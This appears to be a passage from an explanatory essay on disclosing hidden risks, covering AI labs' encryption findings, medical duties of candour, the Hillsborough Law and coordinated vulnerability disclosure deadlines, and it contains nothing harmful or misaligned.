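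The agencies said the threat was not "immediate and widespread", but such a threat could still be immediate for a few people, or widespread in five years. Their phrase has the same weakness as the vague reassurances in the vaccine experiments. One British news report said that the risk was not immediate *or* widespread, which is a much more comforting claim. LBC told its audience that American companies had warned that the encryption underpinning the internet was "no longer safe", but experts who spoke to the Associated Press said that current encryption was not broken.

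Hoaxes spread easily in these conditions. On 4 December the former drug executive Martin Shkreli spread a false story that someone had proved ordinary computers can efficiently solve any problem that quantum computers can. Such a proof might have meant that ordinary computers could break RSA encryption, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny the story in public. He could deny it outright because it was false, but OpenAI could not answer a true rumour so easily without confirming it or lying.

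The clearest effect on users came on 6 December, when the Ethereum Foundation told people to withdraw their money from Tornado Cash, a service that mixes many users' payments so that outsiders cannot trace them. Tornado Cash relies on an elliptic curve called BN254. According to Buterin, that curve already had only about 78 bits of security before any new discovery and might now have about 60, so it was probably safe for small sums but could be broken at very high cost. Buterin thought a national government might also be able to break the stronger curve that Ethereum itself uses.

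These estimates rest partly on rumour. Ian Miers, a cryptographer at the University of Maryland, said that Buterin's account matched what he was hearing, but called his own information third-hand. Charles Guillemet of Ledger, which makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, replied that the figure of 78 bits came from work nobody had reviewed and ignored the enormous memory an attack would need. Another cryptographer, Ariel Gabizon, saw no reason for BN254's old weakness to add to a new one. The foundation's advice may still have been sensible, because moving money unnecessarily costs far less than losing it. But the foundation had to ask users to act on a danger that the people who understood it best would not describe.

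Market prices are a poor guide to how frightened people were. The Wall Street Journal wrote of fears of a "Bitcoin doomsday", as Shostack notes, yet Ethereum's currency was trading 10 per cent higher on the day of the Tornado Cash warning than the day before. Traders may have welcomed the upgrade plan or been reacting to something else.

### What nobody outside can judge yet

Whether the officials chose well depends mainly on how bad the weaknesses are. If breaking the affected algorithms would still take more computing power than any country has, naming them would have done little harm and prevented much confusion. If a government could break them within a year or two, every month it doesn't know where to look may be valuable. The people who know have told the public only that the danger is real and not immediate, which is consistent with both cases.

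The head start would also end, perhaps without anyone noticing, if a less careful group found the same flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic found it separately, and they point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research. The findings are also worth stealing, and the longer the companies keep them secret, the more chances a thief will have.

The warning's effect on upgrades will take longer to measure. An earlier survey found that only 27 per cent of companies were on course to install post-quantum protection in time, so a warning could help many of the rest. Some will move faster because of it, though others may remember that the first alarm ended in a "nothingburger" and wait for proof. OpenAI and Anthropic have set a date for upgrading their own systems, but they have not said when they will tell everyone else what they found.

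## Rules on who decides, when and how

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government decided among themselves what to say about the encryption weaknesses of late 2026. Most others who know of a flaw have less freedom, because rules from a court, a regulator or a published policy already cover part of the decision. Depending on the rule, a doctor, a hospital, the researcher who found the flaw or a government board decides. The Horizon and Georgia cases suggest what to check in each rule. The Post Office gained from its own silence, and for years nobody outside could review it. Georgia's seal had no end date. In neither case had users agreed to any secrecy beforehand.

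### The doctor's privilege

In 1961 the psychiatrist Donald Oken reported that about 90 per cent of the doctors he surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients they had cancer. The doctors said they had learned this from experience, but young doctors held the same view as old ones, and Oken concluded that doctors were mostly acting on their own feelings. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell patients. Better treatment had made the news easier to give by then, but doctors had also dropped their confident belief about what patients could bear.

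*Therapeutic privilege* is a doctor's legal permission to withhold facts that would harm a patient. An American court narrowed it in *Canterbury v Spence* (1972). Jerry Canterbury became paralysed after a back operation and a fall from his hospital bed. His surgeon had not told him that the operation carried about a 1 per cent risk of paralysis, and testified that such a warning might deter patients from surgery they needed or upset them enough to spoil the result. The court held that a doctor must disclose any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant. It kept an exception for patients whom the news would make too ill or distraught to decide rationally, but said a doctor may not withhold a risk merely because the patient might refuse treatment.

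The UK Supreme Court reached much the same position in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery was small and diabetic, which gave her a 9 to 10 per cent chance that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not tell her, because serious injury to the baby was unlikely and she thought women who heard of the risk would ask for a caesarean. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy has cerebral palsy. Earlier British law had largely let doctors follow their profession's accepted practice when deciding what to tell patients. The court ruled that disclosure should depend instead on what the patient needs to know, with an exception only where it would seriously damage the patient's health.

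The reaction each doctor feared was a choice the patient was entitled to make. Little of the privilege is left. Even the nocebo effect would rarely qualify, since headaches and tiredness are not serious damage.

These cases concern the risks of a treatment, but a doctor who has made a mistake can offer the same excuse with a worse motive. The patient does not know that the doctor has withheld anything, so a court usually hears of it only after harm has occurred and somebody has sued. The American Medical Association's ethical code now rejects withholding information without the patient's knowledge or consent, except in emergencies. It advises doctors to ask patients how much they want to know, preferably before there is any news, which removes the need to withhold information secretly.

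### A legal duty to tell

In 1990, ten-year-old Robbie Powell died in Wales of Addison's disease, a treatable failure of the adrenal glands. A hospital had suspected the disease months earlier but had not told his parents. When they sued, the courts found that doctors had no legal duty to give the parents of a dead child a truthful account of what had happened. His father William spent decades campaigning for such a duty.

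England created a legal duty of candour for hospitals in 2014, after an inquiry into poor care at Stafford Hospital, and extended it to other health and care providers the next year. It applies when an unexpected incident has caused at least moderate harm or, in public hospitals, could still cause it, and it has no exemption for upsetting news. The provider must tell the patient in person as soon as it reasonably can, say what it knows and what it will investigate, apologise, and put all this in writing.

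However, the hospital's own staff judge whether an incident is serious enough, so a hospital can avoid the duty by describing the harm as minor. The penalty is also small. In 2020, in the first prosecution under the duty, a court in Plymouth fined a hospital trust £1,600, plus costs, for being slow to explain and apologise for the death of a 91-year-old woman after an endoscopy. A manager who worried only about money would fear a compensation claim far more than such a fine. The duty probably works mainly by giving honest staff a rule to cite when a colleague suggests saying nothing.

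The Public Office (Accountability) Bill would put a wider duty on British officials, with criminal penalties. It is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the football stadium in Sheffield where a crush in 1989 killed 97 Liverpool supporters. Police blamed the supporters and covered up their own mistakes (WSOC-TV, *Britain's Hillsborough Law aims to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*). The House of Commons backed the bill unanimously on 14 July 2026 (The Irish Times, *Hillsborough law on transparency in public office unanimously backed by UK MPs*, 2026), and it then went to the House of Lords. It was still a bill on 29 October, when PoliticsHome published an opinion piece criticising how Parliament was handling it (*The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough*, 2026).

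Under the Hillsborough Law Bill, officials would have to be candid with inquiries and investigations, and misleading the public would become an offence. Mondaq's *The Hillsborough Law Bill* explains that the duty of candour would also cover private companies under contract to a public body. The government's explanatory notes give the example of a software supplier in a scandal like Horizon, so the duty would have covered Fujitsu. The intelligence services would be covered too, but would disclose sensitive material through a "secure process".

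The duty of candour would apply only once there was an inquiry or investigation, so an official who learned of a flaw that nobody outside the organisation suspected could keep quiet without breaching it. The offence of misleading the public may help more in such a case, because officials who conceal a flaw for years usually end up denying it to somebody.

### Writing to thousands of patients

A law can require a hospital to tell patients about an error without explaining how to tell 10,000 of them. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2010), Denise Dudzinski and colleagues argued that hospitals should normally disclose large-scale adverse events even when the risk is small. Dudzinski, a bioethicist at the University of Washington, set out what patients should hear in an interview, *Large-scale adverse events* (2012):

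- what happened, and what the hospital does and does not yet know about it
- how large the risk is
- where to get tests, treatment and answers, for example from a hotline staffed by clinicians
- that the hospital regrets it
- how it is investigating and what it has done to prevent a repeat
- that it will pass on anything more it learns.

The hospital may write or telephone, depending on how serious the injury could be, and it may need to call the press itself. Everyone should receive the same message, and staff from several departments should help prepare it.

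The experience of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) supports most of this list. Its patients complained that letters left out what they needed to judge their risk, and one veteran kept worrying because nobody had told him clearly that his negative test was final. Consulting widely also delayed the VA's letters, which took weeks to approve, and the news leaked in the meantime. A hospital could avoid this by agreeing on a standard letter in advance and phoning patients before it contacts reporters.

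Dudzinski's advice leaves open when a hospital may stop looking for people it cannot reach. Alfandre, Foglia and colleagues (2025), in *How do we know when we have done enough*, divide the work into four steps: identify the event, decide whether disclosure is justified, decide how much effort to put into notifying people, and carry out the plan. It is useful to separate the second step from the third. When the VA's dental clinic in St. Louis failed to reach 43 of 1,812 patients, its duty to tell them was as strong as its duty to tell the rest, but how long to search for them was a practical matter. It makes sense to search longer if the infection is treatable and the patient could infect others than if the only news is a tiny risk that has already passed.

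The hospital still makes both of these decisions itself, and some VA directors lost their posts after disclosures. Someone outside the hospital should at least review any decision *not* to notify patients. This review wouldn't delay any letters, since it would apply only when the hospital had decided not to send them.

### The finder sets a deadline

Someone who finds a flaw in another company's software has less to lose from the truth than the company does, and may gain credit by publishing it. The finder is therefore tempted to speak too soon, while the company is tempted to delay. Coordinated disclosure with a deadline restrains both by giving the company a fixed period to repair the flaw before the finder publishes it.

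CERT/CC (2000), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that helps the makers of systems work with people who find flaws in them, announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after hearing of them, whether or not a repair existed. Before then it tells trusted people who can help, including makers, outside experts, its own sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* argues that researchers who see no responsible route to publication often publish on their own to force the maker to act. CERT/CC shortens the 45-day period if attackers are already using the flaw and lengthens it if the repair means changing a technical standard. Its *Disclosure Timing* also lists a maker's denial that the flaw exists as a reason to publish early, a rule that could have helped the Post Office's postmasters.

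Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, set makers a deadline of 90 days for repairs. Its researchers had previously let makers set the date for more than a decade, during which many repairs took longer than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019). By July 2025, according to the same page, which the team updates, makers had met the deadline for 95.5 per cent of the flaws the team had reported, counting repairs made in a 14-day grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws reported since the grace period began, makers repaired about 85 per cent within the 90 days.

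A deadline only works if makers believe it will be enforced, and Google extended its deadline in only 10 of 2,103 cases. In one of these, it waited 216 days before publishing the Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors. There is no control group, so some of the improvement might have happened without the deadline. But the results are consistent with what Arora and colleagues predicted and with the faster patches that researchers found after flaws were published.

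In July 2025 the team began a trial of partial disclosure. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the maker, the product and the date the deadline would expire. Willis (2025) explains that a fix often has to pass through several companies. A chip maker may fix its code, but the phone makers that use it may not pass the fix on. With early notice, those companies know to ask for the fix. Willis denies that the notice helps attackers, because everyone knows that complicated software has flaws and the notice gives no technical details. This is plausible for a product that thousands of people already attack. A notice about an obscure product would be more of an attention hazard.

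The trial's public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, allows a rough check on the method and the team's fairness. On 3 November 2026 it showed 44 open reports, 33 of them about Apple, Google's chief rival in phones. But it also included six overdue flaws, five of them in Google's own Android or Pixel products. A team protecting its employer would be unlikely to publish that. Willis hoped the list would follow repairs all the way to people's devices, but it does this less well. For 46 of the 57 closed reports from the 2026 list, the date the first device received protection was "Unknown".

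### Shorter deadlines in 2026

AI tools have made it more likely that several people will find the same flaw before it is fixed. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that Google now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes two cases. In April 2026, the security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a bug that let people shop for free at an online store, and learned that ten others had reported it in the previous six weeks. In the other case, a researcher agreed a five-day embargo on a flaw with distributors of the Linux operating system, but other people found and published the same kind of flaw within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready.

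In November both Project Zero and Anthropic shortened their deadlines. OpenAI had instead left its timelines open-ended the year before, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), on the grounds that harder bugs would need more time and closer cooperation.

| Who reports the flaw | Days until publication | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 | October 2000 |
| OpenAI | No fixed number | June 2025 |
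| Project Zero | 90, with no extra time after a repair | November 2026 |
| Project Zero | 60 | February 2027 |
| Project Zero | 30 | January 2028 |
| Anthropic | 30 for serious flaws, 45 for others | January 2027 |

Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026) reports that makers told Project Zero a sudden change would expose unrepaired flaws to attackers, that they might have to repair the bugs it reported ahead of worse ones, and that some companies might stop trying. The staged timetable partly addresses these objections. The researcher Marcus Hutchins predicted that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Natalie Silvanovich of Project Zero replied that volunteer projects had repaired every bug it sent them in 2026 within 30 days, except one that took 31 (both quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*).

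On Project Zero's own list, 38 of the 57 closed reports had taken more than 30 days, and nearly all of those belonged to large companies rather than volunteers. The companies had 90 days and no reason to hurry, so many can probably make repairs faster. The number of reports may be harder to deal with. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects by 2 November and knew of repairs for only 629. Some of the reports were recent, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* notes that the company was also giving maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

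The argument for publishing unrepaired flaws has also weakened in one respect. Project Zero used to say that publishing them hardly helped attackers, because turning one of its reports into a working attack took so much skill. It now assumes that attackers can turn a patch into an attack almost as soon as the patch appears. If AI tools make that easy, they should also make it easier to exploit a detailed report of a flaw that has no patch. A short deadline is still right when attackers would soon find the flaw themselves. Otherwise, it may be better to publish the warning on time and the details later, especially if users can protect themselves in the meantime by switching something off.

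### When the state decides

Governments also find flaws, and may want to use them for spying. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, to decide which flaws to report to makers and which to keep secret. A board drawn from about ten agencies weighs the danger to users, businesses and foreign relations against the value to spies and police, and each year it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. The National Security Agency (NSA), which uses such flaws, runs the board's secretariat.

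The danger of keeping flaws secret became clear in 2017. The NSA had exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows, reportedly for more than five years, before somebody stole its method of attack. Microsoft released a patch in March, and the thieves published the method in April. In May, criminals used it in WannaCry, software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. It disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. The NSA's silence was only part of the cause, because the hospitals could have installed the patch before the attack. But they would have had years to install it if the agency had reported the flaw earlier.

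There was some evidence for keeping flaws secret. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation (2017) studied about 200 flaws that were or had been secret. They estimated that such a flaw lasts nearly seven years on average, and that outsiders discover about 6 per cent of a stockpile each year. On those figures, telling the maker about a flaw would seldom have stopped an enemy who already had it. The surge in duplicate reports suggests that the 6 per cent figure is out of date. A yearly review now looks slow compared with the 30 days that finders are adopting.

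Outsiders cannot judge how the board balances disclosure against secrecy. The government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, including ten that earlier reviews had withheld, but it did not say how many it kept secret. It could publish that number without helping an enemy find any of the flaws.

The American government can also delay what companies tell the public. Under a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, a listed company had four business days to report a serious cyber incident after judging it important to investors. If the attorney general found that a report would endanger national security or public safety, the company could wait 30 days, then 30 more, and in extraordinary cases a final 60. AT&T used this exception in 2024 after thieves took records of calls and texts by nearly all its mobile customers. It learned of the theft in April and told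 the public 12 weeks later. That is a long time for a customer whose safety depended on hiding whom she had called, though the company could not grant itself the delay and the rule limited its length.

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, requires makers to report flaws in their products that attackers are using. These duties took effect on 11 September 2026, the same day the online reporting platform opened, according to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). A maker must warn officials within 24 hours of learning of the attacks and give a fuller account within 72. A final report is due 14 days after a remedy is available. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* adds that the national team receiving a report may, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing it to other countries.

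Makers must also tell affected users, and sometimes all users, but Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers* gives no deadline in hours for this, so users have a vaguer right to early notice than officials do. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that a flaw need not be reported, however dangerous it is, unless someone is known to have exploited it. Horizon's bugs would probably not have had to be reported, because they ruined people without any attacker.

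Before the law passed, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that it would give dozens of government bodies a running list of unrepaired flaws, which spies could misuse or thieves could steal. The exception for delays reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Limiting the duty to flaws already under attack also keeps the list shorter, which is a reason for the limit even though it would have excluded Horizon.

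### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Who might gain from silence | Outside review | Limit on secrecy | Users' say beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapeutic privilege | Doctor, if the fact is a mistake | Court, if the patient sues | None | Only if the doctor asks |
| England's duty of candour | Hospital | Regulator and courts | As soon as reasonably practicable | Through Parliament |
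| Finder's deadline | Maker, who does not decide | Public can check the dates | Usually 30 to 90 days | Little |
| Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Agencies on the board | Mostly inside government | None, but yearly review | None |
| US delay for listed companies | Company and investigators | Attorney general | About 120 days | Public consultation on the rule |
| EU reporting duty | Maker | National security teams | 24 hours for officials, vaguer for users | Through elected legislators |

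A deadline set by whoever finds the flaw does best on the first three tests. Those who would suffer from disclosure do not control the date, and anyone can see whether the finder kept to it. Such a deadline suits software because outsiders can examine software. Patients cannot inspect a hospital's sterilising machine, so hospitals need a duty to report their own flaws and a regulator who inspects their equipment.

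The weakest part of nearly every arrangement is how little say users have. Project Zero asked the makers it deals with most about its new timetable, but the deadline is meant to put pressure on those makers. A hospital that could not patch its equipment in 30 days had at least as much at stake. People who vote for a legislature also approve a policy on contaminated endoscopes only very indirectly. Hospitals could meet the publicity condition by asking patients' groups, before any incident, how small a risk they want to hear about, and publishing the answer. Managers would then find it harder to invent a convenient threshold after an incident.

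### Sandman on how to tell

A rule may require disclosure but leave the wording to someone who still fears the reaction. Peter Sandman, an American risk communication consultant, wrote for such people in *The Risk Communication Case for Revealing Small-but-Scary Risks* (2011). His examples are a chemical factory that is very unlikely to explode and an oral polio vaccine that very occasionally causes polio. Sandman argues that leaving out such facts to help people reach the right decision usually fails, though he admits that he relies mostly on examples and reasoning.

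He gives eight reasons to disclose. Arguments that admit their drawbacks persuade better, and they earn more trust. People feel betrayed when they learn late of something they should have heard earlier. If those who hold the information don't reveal it, their opponents will. People with mixed feelings lean towards whichever side they hear least about, so a speaker who mentions only benefits pushes them towards the risks. Most people overreact briefly to a new danger and then calm down, so it is better if this happens while someone is there to help. A trick that works once will spoil a long relationship. Someone who reassures people has a stronger duty to disclose than someone who warns them.

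The evidence best supports the claim about trust. Frank descriptions of a vaccine's faults raised trust in health authorities, and balanced messages did best among doubters. But the same frankness made people less willing to have the vaccine, and a one-sided message won more support for nuclear power. These results partly fit Sandman's view that one-sided messages work better on people who know little and are not paying attention, which may describe many participants in an online experiment.

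People also often calm down, but not always. The VA's dental patients came back within 18 months, while the veteran with the negative tests was still losing sleep. The evidence that people lean towards the neglected side is largely anecdotal. In one anecdote, Sandman's wife, a psychiatrist, had reluctant patients who grew keener on a drug when she dwelt on its side effects. The finasteride trial is a reason to be careful with that method, because the men who had heard about side effects reported many more of them.

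Sandman also offers a rule of thumb. He guesses that bad news harms its holder about 20 times as much when somebody else reveals it as when the holder does. By the invented hospital's formula, the holder should confess whenever the chance of discovery is above 5 per cent. Like the hospital's sum, the rule relies on a number nobody has measured, and it counts only harm to the holder. Under this rule, a hospital with a 3 per cent chance of discovery would stay silent even if the patients needed treatment. Sandman does say plainly, however, that nobody should withhold a risk that matters to the decision.

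The rule works least well for banks. Silicon Valley Bank announced its own loss and lost a quarter of its deposits the next day. A bank should arrange funding before it discloses a loss, which delays disclosure by days rather than years.

Sandman's last reason needs the most correction, because exaggerated warnings can do harm. He thinks society should tolerate them, much as people put up with a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off for burnt toast. But a false warning about a vaccine can leave children unprotected, and the health agency website that cast doubt on settled evidence about autism made readers less willing to be vaccinated. People also take the battery out of a smoke alarm that goes off too often. Someone who warns the public about a flaw should also give them the reassuring facts, such as which batches are safe or which banks are sound.
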